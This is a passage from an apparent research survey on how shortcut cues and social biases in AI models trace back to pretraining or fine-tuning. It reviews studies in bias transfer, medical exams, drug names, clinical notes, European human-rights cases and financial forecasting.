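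LEVI had the lowest error in every column above, but it's less clear that it worked by weakening spurious cues. On later books, a version that used T5's intermediate layers without the small network did better than the full method, with an error of 1.29, and a small network without T5 reached 1.32. On films, the full combination did better than either part. On other products, LEVI's error rose from 1.30 to 1.52 when it was built on a fully fine-tuned T5, which fits the idea that full fine-tuning adds harmful features.

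LEVI's gains on images varied. It raised accuracy from 74.2% to 75.2% in grading eye disease from low-quality retinal scans. It raised accuracy from 21.6% to 33.6% in recognising objects in unfamiliar styles of picture, but training only the last layer of the pretrained model already gave 31.5%.

Combining models weakens a cue without removing it. In the hospital example, averaging the pretrained model with the one trained from scratch gives weights of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25. When both cues mislead, the score is −0.1, which is closer to the right answer than −0.2 but still wrong. LEVI learns how to combine its parts, so it could do better than a plain average, but it learns this from fine-tuning data in which the template always predicts the right answer.

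The method's main advantage is that researchers don't have to identify the cues beforehand, whereas the earlier remedy from Xue and colleagues needed a dataset balanced across known groups.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Researchers who study social bias have debated whether stereotypes a model absorbs during pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this idea the "bias transfer hypothesis" in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. If this transfer is the main source of the harm, weakening the stereotypes before fine-tuning should also weaken them afterwards.

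They tested the idea on RoBERTa with two tasks. In the first, the model predicted people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The researchers compared how often it was right when the original biography used "she" and when it used "he". In the second, the model was trained on about 130,000 examples to flag toxic comments, and the researchers checked whether it wrongly flagged harmless mentions of groups such as gay or Jewish people.

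Before fine-tuning, the researchers weakened the model's stereotypes with a debiasing method, added random noise to its word representations, or discarded the pretraining entirely. None of this made much difference to the occupation classifier. However much debiasing they applied, it was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he" rather than "she". On the toxicity task, adding noise or discarding the pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

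Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, but a regression linked most of the bias afterwards to the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in how often the model recognised women relative to men. Reducing the pretraining bias by as much as the debiasing method had reduced it for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The pretraining text and the biographies reflect the same culture, which confounds the correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning.

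The fix this would suggest, editing the fine-tuning data, also failed. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. Deleting the comments in the toxicity data that mentioned the groups also left it almost unchanged, except when the model had no pretraining.

### When the fine-tuning data leaves out the feature

The failed removal fits the linear argument. If no training comment contains the word "gay", fine-tuning provides no direct evidence to change what the model already associates with it. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned the word's use as an insult from the web, and their model did label the word toxic when it appeared alone. A model with no pretraining had no such association, so removing every mention prevented the bias. However, even a few remaining mentions taught it the same biases as the pretrained model.

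Balancing the occupations is different, because the biographies still contained evidence about men and women. One possible reason it failed is that the measure reflects more than reliance on gender. If biographies of female surgeons gave less detail about operations, a classifier that ignored gender completely would still recognise fewer of them, even after balancing, because equal numbers wouldn't change what the biographies contain.

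Experiments on images offer more direct evidence about features missing from the fine-tuning data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a model on the altered dataset. They then adapted the model to other datasets that never contained the square. Adding the square to test images still made the adapted model misclassify many that it would otherwise have got right. The effect was largest when they retrained only the last layer, but it remained when they retrained every layer.

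The bias transferred even when only a small fraction of the pretraining images contained the square, and its strength after adaptation was not clearly related to how common the square had been.

More natural features behaved the same way. Salman and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which people appeared with dogs but not with cats, then fine-tuned it on pictures of dogs and cats with no people. The presence of a person still affected its answers. They also fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with no tennis ball category. Adding a round yellow shape to the test images skewed this model's answers but not those of a model trained from scratch.

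A specialised dataset can leave out features in much the same way. Notes from a children's hospital contain no examples that would help a model unlearn an association between old age and severe illness. If the hospital's adult clinic later uses the model, that association could affect its answers, even though it was absent from the children's notes.

### When the fine-tuning data contradicts the bias

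Salman and colleagues also placed the yellow square at random across all classes in the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they trained every layer, but not when they trained only the last. The earlier layers, which turn the image into features, had apparently mixed information about the square with useful information in a way the last layer alone couldn't undo. The last-layer result doesn't apply directly to LoRA, which can still change what the earlier layers compute.

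Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied how much correction is needed when fine-tuning can change every layer. They pretrained one image model to tell men from women, and others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned all the models on 1,024 photographs of faces to recognise 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in how often the model wrongly reported an attribute. The gender-trained model was more biased than the others on only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

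The model's pretraining mattered more when gender correlated strongly with the attribute in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute, a condition close to the idea of extractability. Pretraining mattered less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. With about 512 photographs of people with and without earrings, the choice of pretrained model no longer made a difference. For bags under the eyes, it took about 4,096 photographs, and many specialised datasets are smaller than that.

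A fairly small change in the fine-tuning data could offset bias from pretraining. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the fine-tuned model wrongly reported eye bags 46 percentage points more often in men than in women. Raising the women's share to 30% in the training data alone reduced the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy. Raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points, with a small loss of accuracy. Collecting new photographs worked better than giving more weight to existing ones, since reweighting to 40% left a gap of 17 points.

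Wang and Russakovsky suggest that frozen layers explain why Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias. That fits the test with the randomly placed square. It doesn't explain the results with people and dogs or with tennis balls, where bias survived even when every layer could change. In those tests the fine-tuning data lacked the feature, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's photographs always included both men and women. The two studies agree once we account for this difference.

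The amount of data may also explain why Steed and colleagues found that pretraining played such a small role in the occupation task. With more than 400,000 biographies, the model had many chances to learn the stereotypes during fine-tuning, whatever it had learned in pretraining. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 1,000 notes is closer to Wang and Russakovsky's setting, although their models were image classifiers and far smaller than current language models.

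### Adapting a model by prompting

Users can also adapt a model without training it, by describing the task in a prompt, sometimes with worked examples. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* on four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models had to decide which of two people, identified by occupation, a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose the person with that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

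They measured this once from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation, and again by prompting it to answer a multiple-choice question. Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when they varied the worked examples, including whether these followed or contradicted stereotypes.

The two studies differ in what they changed and how they measured bias, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Steed and colleagues. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so no training could overwrite a bias. Steed and colleagues also measured how strongly the model linked pronouns with occupations before fine-tuning, but how accurately it classified biographies afterwards. Two different measures usually correlate less well than one measure applied twice.

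A high correlation also doesn't mean the bias stayed the same size. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain prompt, while the pattern across occupations remained. For someone deciding whether to use the model, the size of the bias matters more than whether it affects the same occupations as before.

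The correlations were weaker for some other kinds of bias. In questions about people from different groups, they were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the bias before prompting caused the bias afterwards.

They also compared models before and after general instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning partly reduced the bias, but the patterns of bias across occupations before and after tuning had a correlation above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. This is some evidence that stereotypes can survive changes to the weights of large language models. But instruction data covers a wide range of tasks, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning on a narrow dataset that contradicts the stereotype.

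### What pretraining can and can't fix

The part of a model that fine-tuning leaves alone can also be useful. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model deal with kinds of input that are missing from the fine-tuning data, but doesn't stop it from learning the biases in that data. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier:

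final weights = part set by the fine-tuning data + part of the starting weights that the data doesn't affect

In the hospital example, the condition and the template always change together, so the fine-tuning data can set only their combined weight. Fine-tuning contributes weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the hospital cue, the condition and the template, and pretraining contributes (0.6, 0.2, −0.2), so the final weights are (0.6, 0.7, 0.3). Pretraining's weight on the hospital cue is harmful, but its other two weights help, since they favour the condition over the template.

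That benefit disappears if the fine-tuning data contains counterexamples and training runs to completion. The condition and the template then vary separately, so the data determines both weights regardless of their starting values. In the theorem, pretraining matters only for inputs that differ in some way the fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

The proof assumes that training can reach a minimum of the loss. The usual classification loss has no minimum if a linear rule can label every training example correctly, because scaling up the rule's weights keeps lowering the loss. Large networks often fit their training labels perfectly, so the theorem is better treated as a source of predictions to test than as a description of how they learn.

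Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on images. For models trained from scratch, they measured how accuracy on shifted data related to accuracy on ordinary data, then measured how far pretrained models exceeded that trend. In one test, half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while the tints in the test images were random. Nothing in the test images was new, and pretraining gave almost no advantage, as was also the case when only the frequency of the classes changed. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training.

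They found a similar pattern in more natural data. Across 55 pretrained models, the average advantage was larger on sketches and artistic images that looked unlike the training photographs than on those that resembled them. But only 162 of nearly 51,000 sketches resembled the photographs, so the estimate for that group is less certain. On another test set, whose images looked very similar to the original photographs, none of the models gained more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion weights and had trained on 2 billion captioned images.

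Pretraining did help somewhat when 90% of the training images had the tint for their class. So few images had a random tint that they were almost a new kind of input, and the pretrained models may have generalised better from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for the language results of Tu and colleagues, in which pretrained models learned more from a few hundred counterexamples.

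Light fine-tuning was another exception. If a model could do the task before fine-tuning, a low learning rate or a short run preserved some of its resistance to the tint, but also lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. Averaging a fine-tuned model with the original can also help, because the original was not trained on the biased data.

The rule is probably too strong for language models, because the models Lovering and colleagues tested needed no counterexamples when the target feature was the easier one to extract. The linear equation allows for this, since without counterexamples the fine-tuning data can't separate the two features, so the starting weights still matter. In the hospital example, pretraining gave the condition a weight of 0.7 and the template 0.3, instead of 0.5 each.

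If pretraining already covers the variety of cases, the fine-tuning data may not need to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed this with a model trained to recognise blond hair. In the standard dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. The researchers took a small number of photographs of women and used an image editor to change each woman's hair from blond to dark or the reverse. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 of the original and edited images was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole dataset. Although its fine-tuning images showed only women, it also did better on photographs of men than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data.

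Changing only the hair balances all the other features, including ones nobody has thought of. The equivalent for clinical notes would be to rewrite the patient's condition but keep the letterhead, template and style. However, editing can add cues of its own. The image editor sometimes changed skin tone and eye colour along with the hair, so the researchers kept only its changes to the hair. A patient's condition is harder to isolate in a clinical note because it can affect the medication list, the length of the note and the doctor's choice of words.

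## What has been measured in medicine, law and finance

Most studies of shortcuts in specialised fields test a finished model by changing something in a question or document and checking whether the answer changes. This can show that the model relies on a cue, but not whether it learned to do so in pretraining or fine-tuning. Finding that out also requires the base model for comparison or access to the pretraining text, and few studies have either.

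### Exam questions with the familiar answer removed

Much of the medical evidence comes from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. The questions themselves didn't change, so a model that had worked out the original answer should notice that it's missing.

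All six models gave fewer correct answers. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Of the other four, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, and the remaining three each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers.

The models may have relied on recognising a familiar answer, or they may avoid "none of the others" because it is rarely the right choice in exams. *None of the Others* (2025), which applied the method to general exams, found that accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, and that some models did worse than guessing. The paper suggests that those models depended on memorised answers and had probably also learned in pretraining that this option is unlikely. Both habits are shortcuts, but only the first concerns medicine. Bedi and colleagues didn't compare any model with its base, so their results can't show which stage of training is responsible.

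Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a drug that prevents clotting, which usually points to a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians answered 66% correctly on average. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. All four models are now old.

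The gap between doctors and models is less certain than their average scores suggest. About half the questions offered the option of seeking more information, and clinicians can reasonably disagree about when they know enough to act. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of these and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues blame the models' errors on patterns in the training text, but they didn't test this. Three medically tuned models scored close to 0%, well below what guessing would achieve. The team attributes this to tangential reasoning, so the low scores are better evidence that the models failed to answer the questions than that they used a shortcut.

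In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that more than one option in a MedQA question could be correct, instead of only one. The median score fell from 86% to 80%, and four reasoning models stayed above 90%. But scores fell by more than 35% for both MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, and Gemma 3 itself. Medical training probably didn't create this weakness, since the general model has it too. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because the new instruction also makes the task harder by requiring a model to judge each option separately.

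Other researchers have looked for memorised exam questions, with mixed results. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, a 2026 study, found near-perfect accuracy on both published and newly written questions. However, different model families made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* found more signs of leaked questions in MedGemma-27B and Llama 3.3 70B than in three other models. On 200 questions with no sign of leakage, both models' answers were notably less accurate, but their reasoning scored about the same as before on experts' criteria.

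The wording of the options can also reveal the correct answer. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the four options without the question and chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was highest in medical ethics, at 46.8%, where options that mention informed consent or patient autonomy tend to be right. The test can't show at which stage of training the model learned these patterns. Part of the above-chance accuracy also reflects real knowledge, since an option such as "withhold information from the patient" is usually wrong whatever the question.

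### Drug names

A drug can have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and several brand names, such as Advil. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and from 76.6% to 69.7% for Llama 3 70B. The larger models could match more than 97% of the brand and generic names when asked directly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop well.

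The team suspected memorisation and found that 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those from MedMCQA overlapped with Dolma, an open pretraining collection. But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA. If memorised wording were the main cause, accuracy would probably have fallen more on MedQA, unless models can still recognise a well-memorised question after one name has changed. Models may also reason better about generic names because these are more common than brand names in pretraining text. Under both explanations the drop comes from pretraining, but the study doesn't settle which is right.

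The ending of a drug's name can also mislead models. Official names follow a system in which the ending often shows the type of drug, so a doctor who has never heard of a medicine ending in "-cillin" can guess that it's an antibiotic. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on names that joined an invented stem to a real ending, such as "dimicillin". The models often treated these as real drugs of the type the ending suggested, and did so less often when the ending was invented too.

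To find out how much models rely on endings when the drug is real, the team compared the probability of the correct answer under different versions of its name:

ending score = (real ending with invented stem − fully invented name) / (real name − fully invented name)

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 90% for the real name, 20% for a fully invented name and 76% for an invented stem with the real ending. The ending score is then (76 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 0.8, so the ending alone accounts for most of the model's apparent knowledge. The stem is scored similarly, and whatever remains is knowledge tied to the whole name.

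The researchers applied this to 653 drugs using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medically trained version of Qwen. The table shows how many drugs fell into each of the three main groups. In the first task, each model chose a definition. In the second, it answered questions such as whether the drug is effective for a certain condition.

| Model and task | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | No reliable difference from an invented name |
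|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, definitions | 206 | 157 | 250 |
| Meditron, definitions | 204 | 152 | 242 |
| Qwen, uses | 110 | 187 | 258 |
| Meditron, uses | 39 | 97 | 474 |

In the definition task, medical training barely changed the number of drugs for which the model relied on the name's ending, which suggests that this shortcut came from earlier training and survived. In the second task the number fell from 110 to 39, but this wasn't an improvement, because Meditron had started to treat almost any string of letters as a real drug and the ending no longer made much difference. This second fault seems to have come from the medical training.

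The pair may not isolate the effect of medical training. *HealthContradict*, which also compares medical models with the models they were built from, lists Meditron's base model as plain Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version that Mo and colleagues tested. If that is right, the two models also differ in general instruction training.

A search of Olmo 3's training text gives further evidence that the reliance on drug-name endings comes from pretraining. In the definition task, the model relied more on the endings of drugs that appeared less often in that text, although the correlation was weak (−0.21). The other task showed no significant link. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, adds that relying on endings isn't necessarily a problem, because they often carry real information about a drug's class.

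Relying on the ending of a drug's name can cause errors when drugs with the same ending differ. Olmo confused antazoline with naphazoline and described the wrong drug's mechanism. The models rarely mentioned the ending in their explanations, so readers would have had little warning. Asked to explain its choices for 70 ending-driven drugs, Meditron chose the definition that matched the ending 65 times but mentioned the ending only once. Prompting models to reason step by step made them more cautious about invented drugs but slightly less likely to recognise real ones. The problem may extend beyond this naming system, since *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

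### Disease rates by patient group

Some diseases are more common in some groups than in others, so a model that ignored this would lose useful information. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have learned the right differences. It gave models sentences stating that patients with a certain disease are usually from a certain group, and ranked the groups by the probability the model assigned to each sentence. For 15 diseases, it compared these rankings with official US figures.

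The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across all the widely used models in the study, the median was −0.05 and the highest value was 0.33. In the pretraining collection called The Pile, white people were the racial group mentioned most often near 87 of 89 diseases, but in the official figures Indigenous people often had the highest rates.

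The team also tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families pretrained only on The Pile. Their rankings usually matched the counts in The Pile more closely than the real rates, especially for gender, which suggests pretraining as their source. But the top-ranked racial group often differed between the models and The Pile. The counts were rough, since "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white people. The ranking method is also flawed because a model may assign a sentence a low probability simply because the group's name is rare, whatever the disease.

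Later training didn't fix the rankings. Among versions of Llama 2 70B, supervised fine-tuning and preference training hardly changed the order of racial groups. In an earlier Meditron model, continued pretraining on medical text changed the order more but didn't bring it closer to the real rates. These models are old, and the study didn't test whether the rankings affected any diagnosis.

### Hospitals and templates in clinical notes

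The clearest evidence for shortcuts from fine-tuning data comes from classifiers trained on hospital records. Ding and colleagues found that their classifier lost accuracy when the balance of cases between two institutions changed, a problem they call "confounding by provenance". They had earlier studied it in notes from different services within a single institution, so using data from only one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid it.

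Stock phrases in surgeons' notes can also identify a source. *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, a 2026 study at one institution, found that its classifier gave high weight to phrases such as "wish proceed" and "take operative". Neither describes a surgical technique, and both probably come from templates. The notes had many authors, and the templates changed over the years, which should have weakened the link between any one template and a procedure. The researchers haven't tested the classifier on notes from other institutions, so nobody knows whether the phrases would cause errors there.

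### Medical models against their own base models

If medical training replaced a general model's misleading associations with better ones, the medical version should do better on clinical tasks. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared each of ten medical language models with the model it was built from. The team chose the best prompt separately for each model and dataset, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make its base model look worse than it is. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

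| Task | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The medical models scored below their counterparts more often than above them on every kind of test. When the researchers fine-tuned both members of each pair on the task itself, the medical versions gained an average of 1.6% on knowledge questions and had no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

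One of the exceptions, Clinical-Camel-70B, beat its base model on seven of eight clinical-note datasets without worked examples. With three examples, it won on none of the three datasets tested and lost on two. The base model had no instruction training, whereas Clinical-Camel's medical data included conversations, so it may mainly have learned how to answer a question. *Med42-v2* (2024) reports that another family of models improved on the originals, but those models were trained on several of the question collections used to test them.

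*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open models. It tested them on Spain's exam for specialist training and graded their reasons for rejecting each wrong option on 108 questions. The models often reached the right answer by rejecting another option for a bad reason. MedGemma-27B did this about as often as Gemma-3-27B, its general-purpose counterpart. Models were no less confident when their reasons were wrong.

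Comparisons with unrelated models are less informative. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5% and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.2%, but without Gemma's score we cannot tell what the medical training contributed. *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping* found in 2024 that medically tuned models were worse than general ones at identifying rare diseases in clinical reports. The paper attributes this partly to a poor grasp of instructions, which is again different from a shortcut.

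Training on real clinical notes has given better results. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on hospital notes beat much larger general models that relied on prompting alone. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) reports a similar result. Its model, Lang1-1B, has a billion weights and was pretrained on 627 billion tokens of web text and 80 billion tokens of clinical notes. After fine-tuning, it averaged an AUC of 0.85 on five hospital prediction tasks and beat fine-tuned models up to 70 times its size.

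Lang1 also generalised to another hospital system, which would be surprising if it depended mainly on local templates. Before fine-tuning, its predictions stayed close to chance regardless of how much text it was pretrained on. Many of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested had instead been trained mainly on research articles, which are very unlike doctors' notes. That may explain why the studies disagree, although none of them measured how much a model relied on a particular cue.

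### Law: the state and the length of the facts

Some legal models read the facts of a case and predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) identifies several cues that such a model can use instead of the legal argument. One is the state accused, because people bring certain kinds of complaint more often against a few governments. A model that used only this cue could score well and still miss every violation by a state that the court usually clears. Another cue is length, since the court usually needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible case. A third is how information is spread across the sections of the document, which differs between admissible and inadmissible cases.

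A further problem is that the court writes the statement of facts as part of the judgment. Its author may already know the outcome, which could influence which facts they include. A model could then score well on past judgments but do worse on a new application, whose facts the court hasn't yet written up.

In the paper's remedy, a simple model first finds words and other features that predict the outcome. Legal experts then mark the ones that shouldn't matter. The last step is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover an unwanted feature, such as the state, from the main model's internal representation. The main model is trained to predict the outcome while preventing the second network from recovering that feature.

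Removing a cue in this way could lower accuracy on new cases from the same court, because the state does help to predict outcomes there. That drop wouldn't show that the model had become worse at law, so a fair test also has to check whether the model relies on the facts a lawyer would consider important. The correlations come from the court's own cases, which suggests that the model learned them from the fine-tuning data. But a model pretrained on news may already have learned a state's reputation before fine-tuning, and the length cue is the only one it is unlikely to have learned in pretraining.

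### Finance: remembering what happened next

Researchers often test a financial model on old news by having it predict the share prices that followed. If the model's pretraining text includes later reports, it may have memorised the outcome, a problem called lookahead bias. The company's name and the date then act as shortcuts, because they can cue memorised outcomes in past data but can't help predict future prices.

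*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that hiding names and dates removes only some of the cues that could let a model recall what happened. Its example is a company whose shares rose by about 318% the day after news of a US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Even without the name and date, the description of the loan could be enough to identify the company. A model that does equally well on anonymised news may therefore still be relying on memorised outcomes.

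*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each year's headlines with a model pretrained only on text up to the previous year. It then compares these models with the latest model from the same family, whose pretraining data includes text from after most of the headlines. The table shows the results for three models. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk.

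| Model | Return measure, no later text (basis points) | With later text | Sharpe ratio, no later text | With later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Later text improved all three families, although a fourth, ChronoGPT, was weak overall and didn't show the pattern. To isolate the cause, the researchers subtracted the earlier model's score for each headline from the later model's. The difference contains only what the later model added, and for PIT-4B it strongly predicted returns. The paper argues against the explanation that newer models are just better at reading headlines, partly because PIT-4B's yearly versions performed steadily after 2014.

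This is unusually direct evidence that a financial shortcut comes from pretraining. It also suggests that recall was a fairly small part of the two stronger models' success, since they kept 86% to 91% of their return measure without it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a larger effect in tests using the FINSABER framework, where much of the profit attributed to language models disappeared after correcting for lookahead bias and for the omission of failed companies.

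### Finance: fixed preferences

Models can also favour certain kinds of company. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested six models for preferences among sectors, company sizes and investment styles, and found statistically significant differences between sectors in four of them. GPT-4.1 was nearly neutral about company size. This variation suggests that training on financial text doesn't inevitably produce such preferences, but the study can't show which part of training produced them.

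In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3,575 company filings while playing nine roles, such as a risk manager or a credit analyst. Eight of the nine roles gave energy companies their lowest average score, and property companies tended to get the highest. The risk manager's average was −0.355 for energy and −0.303 across all sectors. Real differences between companies, such as worse news in the energy filings, could easily explain a gap this small. A stronger test would keep the facts in a filing the same and change only the sector.

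A model's country of origin may also matter. *MemGuard-Alpha* summarises a study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which ChatGPT was more optimistic and less accurate about Chinese companies than DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's training data may have contained more about these companies, which could explain the difference, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. All of these studies tested general models as released. Fine-tuning could add further preferences, as it did when right-leaning financial advice shifted a model's politics.

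### Useful cues and uncertain sources

Most of the cues in these three fields carry real information, unlike a planted date. This makes them harder to remove than the letterhead, and it is also harder to agree on when a model has gone wrong.

| Cue | When it helps | When it misleads | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar exam answer | The standard treatment is usually right | An unusual detail rules it out | Cannot tell |
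| Ending of a drug's name | It shows the class of drug | Drugs in the class differ | Pretraining |
| Patient group | Disease rates differ between groups | The model has learned the wrong rates | Mostly pretraining |
| Hospital or template | Some hospitals treat sicker patients | The model moves to another hospital | Fine-tuning |
| Accused state | Some states commit more violations of a certain kind | The facts of the case point the other way | Probably fine-tuning |
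| Company and date | A company's past can inform a forecast | The model remembers the outcome | Pretraining |
| Business sector | Sectors face different risks | The filing contradicts the stereotype | Cannot tell |

Only two of these studies come close to separating the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Mo and colleagues compared a medical model with its base and also searched the pretraining text of another model, while *DatedGPT* changed the pretraining text. Neither study varied the cue's presence in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which would take at least four models, one for each combination. The Lang1 team varied the amount of both kinds of training, but measured how well the models predicted, not which cues they used.

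## How shortcuts are found and traced to their source

Swapping a letterhead can expose a shortcut, but tracing the shortcut to its source means comparing models with different training.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a note's letterhead by swapping the letterhead and calculating the share of labels that change, called the flip rate. Some models can give different answers to the same note, so a fair test also runs the unchanged note twice. If 3% of labels change with no edit and 15% change with a new letterhead, the letterhead accounts for about 12 percentage points. The test doesn't require correct labels, but someone has to suspect the letterhead first, and changing one cue at a time misses errors that occur only when two cues mislead the model together.

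*Learning the Wrong Lessons* applied this idea to a less visible cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. A model that links the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" with geography might answer "France" whatever the words mean. The paper reports that even "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" received this answer.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, the team built 21,606 training examples from facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was vague so that models couldn't identify the topic from the vocabulary. The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, an earlier family from Ai2, and tested them with five versions of each sentence. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned model with 1 billion weights, first with the pattern used for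 that kind of fact in training, then with a pattern from another topic.

| Version | Example, to be completed with "France" | Own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 | 0.41 |
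| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that a model relies on the link between grammar and subject only if the model does well on versions that keep the meaning and the familiar pattern, and its accuracy falls sharply when the pattern comes from another subject. The 1-billion-weight model meets both conditions. The larger 13-billion-weight model did not avoid the problem, as its accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40. Versions of OLMo 2 without instruction tuning showed similar drops, so the earlier instruction tuning neither caused nor prevented the problem.

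It's less clear that the models ignored meaning. The antonym example contains two negatives, so saying that Paris lacks a detachment from France is close to saying the two are connected. The models scored poorly on the disfluent sentences, which keep the same order of parts of speech, so that pattern alone wasn't enough to produce the right answer.

Some answers the team marked wrong were reasonable. In one test, the expected answer for "United Kingdom" was "London", but the sentence had the pattern that training had tied to countries, and the model answered "England". The wording was so vague that the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the sentence was about. The fall from 0.93 to 0.42 therefore shows that the model used the pattern, but not that it was wrong to do so.

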